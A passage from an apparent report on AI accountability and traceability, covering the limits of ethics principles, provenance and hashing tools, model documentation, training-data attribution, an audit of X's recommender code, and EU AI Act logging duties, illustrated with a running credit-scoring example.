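By 2019 at least 84 initiatives had published principles for AI, and reviewers had noticed that many resembled the four classic principles of medical ethics. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) warned against being reassured by this resemblance. He argued that principles guide conduct in medicine because medicine has four features that AI development lacks.

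The first is a common aim. Doctors and patients broadly want the patient to get well, and doctors have a fiduciary duty, meaning a legal duty to put the patient's interests first. A developer at the credit vendor has no comparable duty to loan applicants, and the company's main duties are to its shareholders. Medicine also has a long professional history in which scandals produced specific rules. Nazi experiments on prisoners led to the Nuremberg Code of 1947, and the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left black men with syphilis untreated, helped bring about the Belmont Report of 1978. AI developers come from many disciplines and have no shared account of what a good developer does.

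Third, medicine has tested ways to turn principles into practice, such as ethics committees, licensing and precedents from earlier cases. Mittelstadt argues that a team has to turn a principle into more specific norms, and the norms into technical requirements, and that people who agree on the principle may not agree on the norms or requirements. In the credit case, everyone might accept that the bank should be accountable. Fewer would agree that every refused applicant may demand a human review, and fewer still that the bank must keep all inputs for three years and answer within 30 days. Each step needs its own justification, and reasonable people may disagree about it.

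The fourth support is enforcement. A negligent doctor can face a malpractice claim or lose the licence to practise. The main professional bodies in computing can expel a member, but that person can generally keep working. Mittelstadt cites a study in which the code of ethics of one such body, the Association for Computing Machinery, had little effect on the decisions of software engineers and students. He also cites a meta-analysis of research on professional codes generally, which found an effect only where organisations made the code part of their culture and enforced it. *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems* (Williams, Cloete and colleagues, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion from the legal side, that principles such as transparency can have little effect until someone is held accountable for ignoring them.

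The comparison makes medicine look better than it is in some respects. Its codes did not prevent the abuses that prompted their revision, and hospitals and drug companies have commercial pressures too. Mittelstadt acknowledges both points and replies that strict regulation keeps those pressures in check. His reply depends heavily on regulation, which is the support that AI could acquire most quickly. *Actionable Principles for Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Stix, 2021) describes a case in which principles did lead to law. In 2019, an expert group appointed by the European Commission published ethics guidelines with seven requirements, and the Commission then based its proposed duties for high-risk systems on them. Stix considers such cases rare. The EU's AI Act may supply part of Mittelstadt's fourth support in Europe, but it does not turn developers into a profession or give them a common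 aim with the people their systems affect.

### Weighing Tidjon and Khomh's five root causes

Tidjon and Khomh offered five causes for the gap between principles and tools. They based these on their reading and other researchers' work and did not test them. A good explanation should show why fairness had many tools in 2022 but controllability had almost none.

Of the possible explanations, a lack of metrics best fits the shortage of tools for accountability, traceability and controllability. Engineers had measures for fairness, privacy and robustness, and all three had tools. Tidjon and Khomh recommend developing more metrics, including for accountability and traceability. The example of the two banks suggests that such metrics will help only if they cover the organisation as well as the model.

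They also blame what they call human bias. By this they mainly mean that technical people do most of the translation from principle to tool, and that complex values are hard to put into a usable design. Mittelstadt's account of translation and the confusion among Morley and colleagues' interviewees both support this explanation. It also fits the unevenness, because people with a computing background would naturally start with the parts they can compute.

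There is real support for the claim that complexity, the third cause, makes fault hard to determine, but it doesn't explain well why some principles have more tools than others. If complexity prevented people from building tools, explainability should have had the fewest, yet several programs in the review helped people interpret models or data.

Poor diversity among researchers and policymakers is a reasonable concern, but there is little evidence that it caused the shortage of tools for accountability, traceability and controllability. Teams dominated by white men would seem more likely to neglect fairness between groups, yet fairness has the most software. Including a wider range of professions might make more difference here, since lawyers and auditors know more than programmers about how the bodies that hold people to account work.

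The remaining cause is industry funding, which Tidjon and Khomh say steers university research towards the funders' needs. This is plausible and fits the evidence on cost, because companies have little reason to fund tools that help outsiders challenge them. But companies built several of the tools on the list, including IBM's software for documenting models. Tidjon and Khomh recommend more partnerships between universities, government and industry, with clear terms on ownership and publication, so they evidently think the problem is how the partnerships work. Their list of causes has no separate entry for long supply chains or for who pays, although the evidence for both is stronger than the evidence for diversity or industry funding.

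### Aviation, finance and the claim that inscrutability is a choice

Kroll argues that every system can be understood. People build a system for a purpose and decide that it is good enough for that purpose before using it. Others can examine their reasons for that decision, even if nobody can follow the model's arithmetic. Reviewers can also measure the system's inputs, outputs and effects on people. Kroll would call it malpractice for a company to apply a learning method to its data without considering what the result should capture. In his example, a credit model might learn that well-dressed people repay more often. A careful team would reject that model during testing, because good clothes do not make anyone creditworthy.

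Complex systems can come with strong guarantees, as aircraft do. Aircraft engineers begin with properties that must always hold. For example, moving a control in the cockpit must always move the matching surface on the wing. From this property they derive requirements, such as having several motors drive each surface in case one fails. Developers in safety-critical fields also write an assurance case, a document meant to convince a sceptical expert that the system works as intended.

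The comparison holds for everything around the credit model. Engineers can guarantee that the bank stores a record of every refusal before sending it, or that a named manager can suspend the model within a minute. They can also make decisions reproducible, and Kroll considers it poor engineering not to. These ordinary requirements would give the bank much of the traceability and control it needs, even if the measurement problem remains unsolved.

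Engineers cannot guarantee that a lending model's judgements are correct. "Refuse only people who would not repay" cannot be a property that always holds, because nobody knows in advance who would repay. Lenders also face far less pressure to investigate errors than the aviation industry does, because a crash is impossible to miss, whereas a wrongful refusal looks like any other refusal. Aviation's record on accountability is also mixed. Data & Society's *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, a history of autopilot and cruise control, describes a persistent focus on human responsibility even as automation replaced human action. Strong technical guarantees evidently do not ensure that the right person is held accountable when something goes wrong.

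Kroll notes that US credit laws require lenders to notify people of adverse decisions, which gives applicants a chance to have errors corrected. Lenders have had to build this into their operations, and they can't use the complexity of a scoring system as a reason not to notify applicants. But he also describes how lenders marketed risky home loans to minorities before the financial crisis of 2008. Their risk models then failed at the same time, and the foreclosures fell mainly on communities that were already poor. Rules about individual decisions did not prevent a failure that was visible only across many loans. Finance also had regulators long before it had machine learning, while many other users of AI have no established forum to answer to.

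Kroll's argument is weakest where the purpose is unclear. A company that trains a general-purpose model cannot have judged it fit for lending if it never considered lending. The bank that adapts the model makes that judgement, but it may know little about the training data. If it rents the model as an online service, it may also be unable to rerun an old decision after the provider withdraws that version. Somebody still chose to use the system, as Kroll argues, and a forum can ask the bank why it did so without the information it needed.

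## Tracing how a system was built

In Kroll's *Outlining Traceability*, traceability covers a system's purpose and the decisions behind its design, as well as a history of files. Ojewale and colleagues also include the people or organisations responsible for those decisions.

Suppose the bank retrained the model only on loans made since 2021. A file history could show that somebody had removed the older loans, but an ombudsman would also want to know why, and who agreed to it. The bank may have had a good reason, such as a change in its lending rules, or it may just have been saving storage. Most available tools are good at recording that the loans were removed but much worse at capturing why.

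### Fingerprints for data, code and models

Many version-control programs identify each saved state of a file by its cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file that changes if the file changes. A hash tree combines the hashes of several items, two at a time, into a single value called the root.

In a toy version with two-digit fingerprints, the vendor's dataset has the fingerprint 17, the preparation code 42, the settings 29 and the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) 63. The rule for combining two fingerprints is to multiply the first by 3 and the second by 7, add the results, and keep the last two digits. Then someone changes one row of the data, marking a repaid loan as a default, and the dataset's fingerprint becomes 54.

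| Step | Original data | One row changed |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 17 | 54 |
| Dataset and preparation code | 3×17 + 7×42 = 345, so 45 | 3×54 + 7×42 = 456, so 56 |
| Settings and weights | 3×29 + 7×63 = 528, so 28 | 28 |
| Root | 3×45 + 7×28 = 331, so 31 | 3×56 + 7×28 = 364, so 64 |

The root changes from 31 to 64, even though only one of the four items changed. A two-digit fingerprint would be useless in practice, because about one dataset in a hundred would share it. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, has about 10⁷⁷ possible values.

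A hash tree also lets the vendor prove that one item is in the tree without revealing the others. An auditor who holds only the root, 31, can check the dataset if the vendor provides it with the values 42 and 28. The auditor computes 17 from the data, combines it with 42 to get 45, and combines that with 28 to get 31. The same method works for single rows. In a tree of a million loan records, 20 fingerprints are enough to show that one borrower's record was in the dataset.

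A matching root shows only that these are the items somebody fingerprinted. If the vendor keeps the only copy of the root, it can alter the data and compute a new root, so an outsider needs to hold a dated copy. The vendor could also fingerprint a clean dataset and train the model on a different one, and the four values would still combine correctly. To detect this, an auditor could retrain the model from the recorded items and compare the results, though randomness in training often makes an exact match impossible. The root also doesn't show whether the vendor chose good items, because a dataset full of mislabelled loans still has a valid fingerprint.

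Many platforms identify a system by a name such as "credit model, version 3". Somebody can give that name to a different model, whereas a fingerprint identifies one exact file. *From Traceability to Justifiability*, a preprint by the independent researcher Rashid Azarang, describes one organisation whose fingerprints were all correct while the release name was wrong for twelve releases in a row.

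Azarang also surveyed the documentation of 47 platforms for releasing software or for running models and agents. None of them, by default, records a fingerprint covering everything that shapes an AI system's behaviour: the model version, its instructions, the tools it can use, and its retrieval and runtime settings. Of the 27 platforms that serve models or agents, 16 give this whole set a fixed version number, but staff can change the pointer that determines which version is in use. Some platforms may record more than their documentation describes. A chat assistant needs such a broad fingerprint more than a simple credit model does, because someone can rewrite the assistant's instructions without touching its code. A simple credit model can do without one if its settings sit alongside its code.

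### Who did what to which item

Fingerprints identify files but not the people who worked on them. PROV, a standard that the web standards body W3C published in 2013, can also record the people. It describes an item's history through standard links between entities, such as a dataset; activities, such as cleaning it; and agents, which can be people, organisations or programs. In the credit case, a PROV record might link cleaning run 12 to the raw loan file it used, the cleaned file it generated, and Maria, the analyst who carried it out for the vendor. An investigator or a program could then follow the links back from the model to the cleaned file, the cleaning run and Maria.

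In *AI Model Passport*, Kalokyri, Kalantzopoulos and colleagues (2025) applied PROV to a European research project with scans from more than 14,300 prostate cancer patients. Their software, AIPassport, tracked the development of a model that outlines lesions on the scans. For each preparation step, it stored the inputs and outputs, the script, the software versions and the settings, with a checksum for each file. The underlying data model also includes fields for each scan annotator's name and years of experience, because poor annotations can make the trained model worse.

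AIPassport collects most of this automatically, but the developer has to enter the model's purpose, possible misuses, licence and owner by hand. No program can extract these facts from the files, and they are among the most important to Kroll's version of traceability. The framework also keeps details only of the model the developers finally chose, because storing every training run would add too much overhead. An auditor would therefore have trouble finding out which alternatives the developers rejected, one of the questions Kroll thinks reviewers should ask.

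The checksums use MD5, a hash function, and researchers have known since 2004 how to construct two different files with the same MD5 value. MD5 will catch an accidental change, but a dishonest developer could prepare two such files in advance and later swap one for the other.

Kalokyri and colleagues show that their AIPassport software can record a real project, but they do not test whether the records help anyone find a fault. They call the software open source, although only project members could access the code when the paper was published. AIPassport does not yet monitor models in operation.

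Adding this kind of lineage to an existing system can take a great deal of work. *Data Traceability for Privacy Alignment* (Liao, Thipireddy and Weitzner, 2025) cites an estimate from a leaked Facebook memo that comprehensively tracking the company's internal use of personal data would take five years and hundreds of person-years of programming.

### Component lists and signed models

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components in a program. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now also have fields for models and datasets. If researchers discover that a public dataset contains fabricated loan records, a bank with such lists can search them for every model trained on that dataset. The search will miss a model if its supplier left the dataset off the list, whether by mistake or on purpose.

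Signing protects a model on its way from the vendor to the bank. The vendor computes the root fingerprint of the model's files and signs it with a secret key. The bank checks the signature with the matching public key, recomputes the root fingerprint from the files it received, and compares it with the signed one. If the signature is valid and the fingerprints match, the files came from whoever holds the secret key and nobody has altered them since, but the model may still be badly trained.

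Outsiders can benefit from signatures only if developers publish the files that the signatures refer to. Azarang examined 15 public software projects chosen because they use tools that produce signed statements about how a release was built. Seven published only source code, so there were no finished files to check against the statements. Of the seven projects that Azarang could measure, five published evidence that fully supported what they declared. The sample is small, and the two rounds of grading often differed on details, but the five projects were the same in both.

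A bank that rents a model as an online service receives no files. Azarang cites *Silent Updates*, a study of nine companies that sell access to their own models and seven that host models. None of the providers published information that would let an outsider verify that the model in service was the one described in its documentation.

### Written documentation and why it falls out of date

Ombudsmen and loan officers also need a description of the system that they can read. A model card is a short document that states what a model is for, which uses are out of scope, what data its developers used, how well the model performs for different groups and what ethical problems the developers considered. Data cards and datasheets are similar documents for datasets, and explain who collected the data, how they collected it and what gaps it is known to have.

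The EU's AI Act will make documentation of this kind a legal duty for high-risk systems. Article 11 requires the provider to prepare technical documentation before the system goes on the market and to keep it up to date. An annex lists what it must contain, including the system's purpose, the main design choices and the reasons for them, where the training data came from and how the provider selected and cleaned them, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. This comes closer to Kroll's standard than any of the tools above, because it covers reasons and the people responsible as well as files. Authorities can demand the documentation, but the provider doesn't have to publish it, so a refused applicant may never see it.

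Voluntary documentation of AI models has often been incomplete. *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (Bhat, Coursey and colleagues, 2022) examined 132 documents for 22 kinds of information, mostly drawn from the original proposal for model cards. The sample included documents for popular models on the sharing site Hugging Face, company models, and projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. Eighteen of the 22 kinds of information each appeared in fewer than half of the documents. Only 32 per cent of the documents described when not to use the model, and 35 per cent mentioned bias or ethics. Fewer than 10 per cent described how the developers had dealt with ethical problems.

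These figures overstate how well models are documented, because Bhat and colleagues counted an item as present even if the text was vague. For example, one company wrote only that it had tried to avoid bias by leaving out demographic data. Hugging Face's encouragement also seems to have had little effect. It had labelled its description pages "model cards" and offered training in writing them, yet the models it hosted were on average no better documented than GitHub projects that never mentioned model cards.

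Documentation that starts out accurate can become wrong as developers keep improving a model, often with new data. The documentation is kept in a separate file, and developers can retrain the model without opening it. Teams under pressure to release quickly also tend to put off writing documentation.

Bhat's team built DocML, a tool that opens a panel beside the notebook in which a data scientist writes code. The panel shows the sections of a model card with a short explanation of each. DocML also links sections to the code they describe and warns about empty ones when the user exports the card. In an experiment, 16 people with experience of sharing models each spent about 40 minutes choosing a model, developing another and updating an incomplete model card. Half of them used DocML.

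Three of the eight DocML users wrote about ethics, for example about the model's use of race as an input, and nobody in the other group did. This is weak evidence, because all three would still be in the DocML group one time in ten if the tool made no difference. The effect on navigation was clearer. Seven of the eight DocML users followed the links to find the relevant code, while most of the other group scrolled up and down the notebook looking for it.

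DocML did not help people notice errors. The researchers had planted three mismatches between the model card and the code, and participants corrected 10 of a possible 24 without the tool and 9 with it. Prompts may therefore broaden what developers write about without making it more accurate. The experiment also could not show whether prompts work on people who have forgotten about model cards, because the researchers had just reminded everyone of them. A program that compares the recorded settings with the code would catch such mismatches better, and the development team could require this check before release.

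### From an output back to the training data

Even with a perfect lineage, the ombudsman would know only which loans were in the training data, not which of them led the model to refuse this applicant. Training-data attribution tries to identify those loans. The most direct method is to remove one training example, retrain the model and see how the output changes. Repeating this for millions of examples is impractical, so researchers estimate the result with influence functions.

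For a training example *z* and an output *q*, the estimate is

influence(*z*, *q*) = *g_q* · *H*⁻¹ · *g_z*

Here *g_z* describes how the model's error on the training example changes as its weights change, and *g_q* does the same for the output. *H* describes how sharply the total training error curves around the final weights. A high value of the formula suggests that learning from the example also made the output more likely. The formula assumes that training stopped at a point of lowest error, which is rarely true of large models. *H* is also too big to compute exactly, so every practical method approximates it.

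Measuring the effect of one example at a time can also hide an error that many examples share. Suppose the training data contain 1,000 loans to taxi drivers, of which 300 are marked as defaults, 200 of them because of a faulty import. A model that learns the average will give taxi drivers a 30 per cent risk of default. Removing one faulty record lowers this only to 29.9 per cent, which makes the record look harmless, but removing all 200 lowers it to 12.5 per cent.

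Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether influence functions find the training examples that a model learned from. They chose a feature of language or a fact, such as that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, and trained one small language model with the sentences that contained it and one without, to confirm that the model learned it from those sentences. They then checked whether three influence methods pointed to those sentences. The high-scoring examples were relevant on average but did not always contain the feature or fact, and the results varied with the method, the size of the model and the feature. They also cite a study of much larger models by Ruis and colleagues (2025), in which documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 highest-scoring ones in only 30 to 55 per cent of cases.

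*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates only weakly matched what happened when researchers removed or reweighted the data. The proper check is to retrain from scratch without the suspect examples, which *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) calls intractable in most practical settings. Different methods can also give different answers. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose the method that best suits their claim, so a forum that receives such evidence should ask which other methods the company tried.

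Text matching avoids these calculations. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that searches the complete training data of OLMo, a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI. The largest model's training data contain 4.6 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. The system's index sorts every position in the training text alphabetically by the words that follow it. The system finds the longest passages of an answer that also occur word for word in the data, keeps the rarest, and shows up to ten source documents for each. This takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical answer.

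If the model states that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, a user can open a training document with the same words and judge whether its source is reliable. Liu and colleagues caution that a match does not show that the document caused the answer. The model may have learned the fact from hundreds of other pages, some worded differently, and might have written the same sentence without that document. A document can also shape an answer without sharing a phrase with it.

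Matching also has technical limits. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) points out that OLMoTrace merges overlapping matches, so a highlighted passage may not appear in full anywhere in the training data. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and other identifiers. It did well on fragments of seven tokens but much worse than a rival method on fragments longer than 15 tokens, because each new name interrupted the match. A developer could easily exploit this to hide copied code.

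Text matching can't help the refused applicant, because a credit score contains no phrases to look up. The bank's staff could use influence estimates to find past loans worth checking. To show that those loans caused the refusal, the bank would have to retrain the model without them, which is much more feasible for a small credit model than for a large language model.

### Where the trail ends in X's recommender

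The social network X has published much of the code that chooses which posts its users see, which gives outsiders a rare chance to trace a working system. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) audited the roughly 615,000 lines of code X released in September 2025. They started from the finished timeline and traced each decision back to what produced it. Wherever code in use depended on something X had not released, they recorded a dead end.

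They found 13, and in three of them the logic is public but the values it runs on are not. For example, X's system predicts how likely a user is to like a post, reply to it or share it, multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results. All 30 weights in the public code are zero, and X sets the real ones elsewhere. An outsider can see that the system can reward replies, but not whether it rewards them more than likes.

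The other ten dead-ends are models, services or lists whose workings are missing entirely. They include the main ranking model and the labels, such as "spam" and "low quality", that X's language model, Grok, can attach to posts. The release does not define these labels. Even if X published Grok's instructions and weights, the model might label the same post differently when an auditor ran it again. The auditor would also need the labels X stored at the time, which are part of the running system's records.

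X's treatment of paid verification shows how a traceable rule can become hard to trace once a model replaces it. In 2023, if a post's author was verified and paying, X's code multiplied the post's score by four for the author's followers and by two for everyone else. Anyone could read that rule and object to it. In the 2025 release, those multipliers no longer run. The author's verification status is now one of the ranking model's inputs, and the release does not show how much weight it has.

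Old code in the release could also mislead an auditor. Bekavac and Mayer found 36 references to undefined settings in code from 2023 that the current product never reaches. They would have reported these as further dead-ends if they had not first checked which code was in use. They could check this only within the release, and outsiders cannot confirm that X runs the published code. X's chief executive said in 2023 that the company would update the algorithm every 24 to 48 hours, but the public version has had only two substantial updates. In January 2026 X published a separate, rewritten version, which the audit does not cover.

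Even so, the audit gives regulators and researchers a precise list of what to ask for. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request non-public data from very large platforms. A request for "the production values of the 30 ranking weights" is much harder to evade than a general request for transparency.

### What large developers disclose about training data

OLMoTrace works because the Allen Institute publishes all of OLMo's training data, which most large developers do not do for their models. In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, a yearly scorecard led by Stanford researchers, major developers averaged 40 points out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. Part of the fall may be due to new questions and newly included companies. Training data was among the subjects developers disclosed least about. Scores ranged from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and Midjourney, so commercial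 pressure alone cannot explain the secrecy.

Since August 2025 the AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. A bank that builds on such a model can use the summary to see what kinds of sources the model was trained on, but cannot check whether they included a particular document or record.

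## Recording what a running system did

Even with a perfect lineage, the ombudsman would know which model the bank had in service, but not what happened to a particular application. The bank can only establish that from an event log, and it has to write the entry when the decision is made, because nobody will remember the case three months and 180,000 applications later.

### What an entry about one refusal needs

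Suppose the applicant's credit file wrongly listed a €9,400 debt she had already repaid. To find this error and its effect, an investigator would need roughly the following.

| Item | Example | What an investigator can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 March, 10:42:07 | Find the rules in force at that moment |
| Identifier | Application 88213 | Find other entries about the same case |
| Inputs | Income €31,000, debts €9,400 | Compare them with the applicant's papers |
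| Model and settings | Fingerprint of the model, cut-off 560 | Rerun the right version |
| Output | Score 548, refusal | Check that the rerun gives the same score |
| Human action | Officer 17 confirmed after 4 seconds | Judge whether anyone reviewed the case |
| Reason | "Below cut-off, no documents checked" | Judge whether the refusal was justified |

The log has to hold the inputs as the model received them. If it holds only a customer number, the investigator will look up the applicant's debts as they stand in June. If the credit bureau corrected its error in April, the refusal will look inexplicable.

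Software can fill in every row except the last. It can record that the score was below the cut-off, but an officer has to explain why that was enough to refuse this applicant. A busy officer may paste the same phrase into several hundred files a day. The four seconds recorded in the row above are a useful check on such phrases.

The audit-trail design by Ojewale and colleagues records the same core fields for every event: a time, the system and the actor, the type of event, identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment, and a space for details. Because the identifiers stay the same throughout the lifecycle, the bank in their mortgage example could list everything that happened to its chat assistant around the date of the complaint. The bank would still have to interview staff to find out why the customer got bad advice, because, as Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge, a trail establishes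 the order of events and not their causes.

### What developers log in practice

Developers rarely log this much. *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) reports 2,937 lines of code that write to a log in the 85 open-source projects mentioned earlier. Two researchers sorted a random sample of 340 of these lines by what each recorded.

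Of the 340 lines sampled, 249 (73 per cent) recorded no measurement, usually just a debugging message or general information. Another 48 recorded training settings, 17 the model's performance and 15 its weights. The researchers could not classify the other 11. They needed no category for fairness or privacy, so at most those 11 lines, about 3 per cent of the sample, could have dealt with either subject.

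Low use of fairness libraries may partly explain the result for fairness. Only 14 of the 85 projects called one, so a random sample would contain few fairness measures even if those projects logged them diligently. Low use is a less likely explanation for privacy, because 26 projects called privacy libraries, 5,120 times in total. The study also examined code rather than the logs of running systems, so it would miss decisions that a bank, for example, might store in a database.

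The developers gave similar answers. Foalem and colleagues asked them whether their logging supported responsible AI, and twelve replied. One answered, "In no way, because the top-down commitment is missing." Another logged only system events, to fix performance problems and look for data leaks. These replies illustrate the problem, but the survey's overall response rate of 0.8 per cent is too low to show how common it is.

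Logs of system health can miss the failures that matter to loan applicants. Nirujan and colleagues point out that a model can get worse when the incoming data change, even though memory and processor use stay normal. Foalem's team recommends logging measures of fairness between groups, the settings that determine how much privacy a model offers, and SHAP values. In the credit case, a SHAP value stored with the refusal would have immediately shown how much the €9,400 debt lowered the score.

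### What the AI Act requires

Three articles of the EU's AI Act deal with the logs of high-risk systems. Article 12 requires these systems to be designed so that they can record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a guide from the German electrical engineering association, the recording must help identify risks and significant changes to the system, let the provider follow its performance after sale, and let the deployer monitor it in use.

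Article 19 requires the provider to keep the automatically generated logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 places the same duty on the deployer, and also requires it to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and to inform the provider of risks. In the credit case, the bank runs the model on its own computers and so holds most of the logs. As a financial institution, it would keep them with the other records that financial law requires.

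Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Those systems must record when each use started and ended, which database they searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. A refused loan applicant would benefit from a similar list, but for credit scoring the Act leaves the details to the provider and to technical standards.

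### Two standards that are still unfinished

The standards bodies have split the work. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the draft of international standard 24970 on AI system logging, covers the technical side. *AI trustworthiness framework*, the European Committee for Standardization's (CEN) draft prEN 18229-1, builds on it and connects it to the AI Act. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that this division avoids developing the same standard twice. If the Commission cites the finished European standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities will presume that a provider who follows it complies with the requirements it covers.

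According to the 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970, a log entry can include a time, a source, a code for the type of event, the data and a severity level. Three kinds of event can trigger an entry: ordinary operation (such as a user's request), automated monitoring (such as a warning that the data have drifted) and human oversight (such as an override). The provider chooses which events to log according to risk and must justify that choice in its technical documentation. The documentation must also cover the accuracy of the timestamps and what the system does if the log runs out of space. A bank would want to settle that last point early, because nobody can reconstruct the decisions a model makes if it keeps scoring after the log is full.

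The introduction to CEN's draft says that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running, so the draft has a section on continually reassessing which events to log. It also defines an event to include an expected change that doesn't happen. For example, if staff normally override about 20 refusals a day, a week without any overrides would be worth recording.

CEN interprets traceability under Article 12 rather narrowly. The logs must let an authority or the provider verify that the system worked like the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The bank could prove both and still be unable to explain a particular refusal. The draft partly compensates by counting interference with fundamental rights as harm, so a provider that identifies discriminatory refusals as a hazard would have to log events that help people analyse them. The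 benefit to the applicant will depend on how thoroughly the provider assesses the risks.

Neither standard was finished in June 2026. Smith reports that by then ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and prEN 18229-1 had gone out to national standards bodies for comment. *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a project page of the German standards institute DIN, already gives the international standard's title as ISO/IEC 24970:2026 but labels the European version a final draft. CEN lists 30 May 2027 as the publication date for prEN 18229-1. If CEN keeps to that date, providers of credit models will have about six months to apply the standard before their duties begin. The first European standard for the Act, announced in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* after its approval in June, deals with quality management.

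### How a log can reveal tampering

A bank facing a lawsuit may be tempted to edit its log. Ojewale and colleagues guard against this with a hash chain, in which each entry is stored with a hash that depends on the entry and the previous hash. The two-digit rule used above for datasets can illustrate this if the previous hash is multiplied by 3 and the new entry's fingerprint by 7. The chain needs a fixed starting value, here 10.

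| Entry | Fingerprint | Calculation | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Application arrives | 23 | 3×10 + 7×23 = 191 | 91 |
| 2. Model gives a score of 548 | 58 | 3×91 + 7×58 = 679 | 79 |
| 3. Officer confirms after 4 seconds | 36 | 3×79 + 7×36 = 489 | 89 |
| 4. Bank sends the refusal | 71 | 3×89 + 7×71 = 764 | 64 |

An auditor checks the log by repeating the calculations. Suppose someone at the bank deletes entry 3 to hide how little time the officer spent on the case. Entry 4 now follows entry 2, so the auditor computes 3×79 + 7×71 = 734, which gives a hash of 34. The stored hash is 64, so the auditor can tell that something is missing. Editing an entry also causes a mismatch. If someone changes the score in entry 2 and the entry's fingerprint becomes 12, the auditor gets 57 instead of 79.

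Someone who controls the whole log can avoid both mismatches. After deleting entry 3, the bank can replace the 64 in entry 4 with 34, and the shortened chain passes every check. In a longer log, it would also have to recompute all later hashes, which takes a computer moments. Removing entries from the end doesn't require recomputing any hashes. If the bank deletes entry 4, the remaining hashes, 91, 79 and 89, are still correct. Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain confirms that nobody has truncated the log, but replaying it reveals a cut at the end only if the auditor knows from another source where the log should stop.

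As with a hash tree, an outsider needs to hold a recent hash. If a regulator received the value 64 that evening, the bank can no longer present a chain that ends in 34 or 89. Ojewale and colleagues suggest depositing hashes with an outside timestamping or transparency service, or having a neutral party run a shared ledger. The hash reveals nothing about the applicant. The bank could still falsify entries made since the last deposit, which means up to 2,000 decisions if it deposits a hash once a day, or about 250 if it deposits one every hour of an eight-hour day.

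Digital signatures help when several organisations write to the same log. The bank could rebuild and re-sign its own entries, but it could not forge an entry signed by the vendor.

A chain cannot reveal an event the bank never logged, or a false statement it logged on time. An auditor has to look for these by comparing the log with independent records. If the bank sent 900 refusal letters on a day when its log shows 870 refusals, the bank needs to explain the 30 extra letters.

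### Why rerunning a decision can fail

With the complete log entry and a copy of the model, the investigator can rerun the decision, because a typical credit model gives the same score whenever it receives the same inputs. She first enters the logged figures and confirms that the score is 548. Then she changes the debt from €9,400 to zero, and the score rises to, say, 583, above the cut-off of 560. The wrong entry in the credit file therefore caused the refusal, and the bank owes the applicant a new decision.

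This method works less well for language models. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose the bank's mortgage assistant recommends an unsuitable product in 30 per cent of conversations like the customer's. A single rerun would miss the fault 70 per cent of the time, and ten reruns would all miss it about 3 per cent of the time (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028). If a rerun produces the bad advice, this proves that the assistant can give it, but only a record of the original answer can show whether this customer received it.

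Setting the software to choose the most probable token every time removes the deliberate randomness, but small differences can remain because computers round their results. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits can get two different totals for 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the sum to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Online services often process requests from many users together, which can change the order of additions from one run to the next. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the software chooses, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

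The model may also have changed. *From Traceability to Justifiability* gives an example from Vercel, a web application host. A Vercel deployment cannot change after release, but a customer's routing rules can send its requests to a different model without a new deployment. OpenAI scheduled its storage of customers' prompt versions to end on 30 November 2026, which leaves customers to keep that history in their own code repositories.

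An AI agent is even harder to rerun, because a second run might send another email or find that a website has changed. Logs for language models and agents therefore have to preserve the system's original output, any documents it retrieved and any replies it received from other programs.

### How long to keep the entries

The six-month minimum in Articles 19 and 26 would cover the applicant, who wrote after three months, but it might not cover discrimination that becomes visible only across several years of loans. CEN's draft goes further for systems that could cause irreversible harm, requiring the provider to arrange for logs to last until people can identify the harm and trace it to its source.

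Data protection law favors deleting the entries sooner, since six months of them would contain the incomes and debts of about 360,000 applicants. The bank needs a retention period it can justify, for example one based on the time limits for complaints and lawsuits, and a rule that suspends deletion once someone complains. After that period, it could erase names and exact figures but keep the model version, the outcome and totals for each group, which would still allow research into discrimination.

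A hash chain exists to make deletions visible, but the bank can still delete personal details without breaking the chain if it keeps them in a separate file and includes only their fingerprint in the chain. When it deletes the file, the fingerprint remains and the chain still passes the check. The audit-trail design for language models is similar. Its shared log can hold hashes and redacted summaries, and point to fuller records under stricter access controls.

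A fingerprint alone may not protect privacy. Most incomes are round numbers below a few hundred thousand euros, so a thief could compute the fingerprint of every plausible income and look for a match. The bank can prevent this by adding a long random number to each record before computing the fingerprint, and deleting that number together with the record. The bank also has to keep the full record for as long as complaints are likely, because with the fingerprint alone, an investigator could confirm a figure that the applicant supplies but could not discover which figure the model received.

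### Whether the records justify a release

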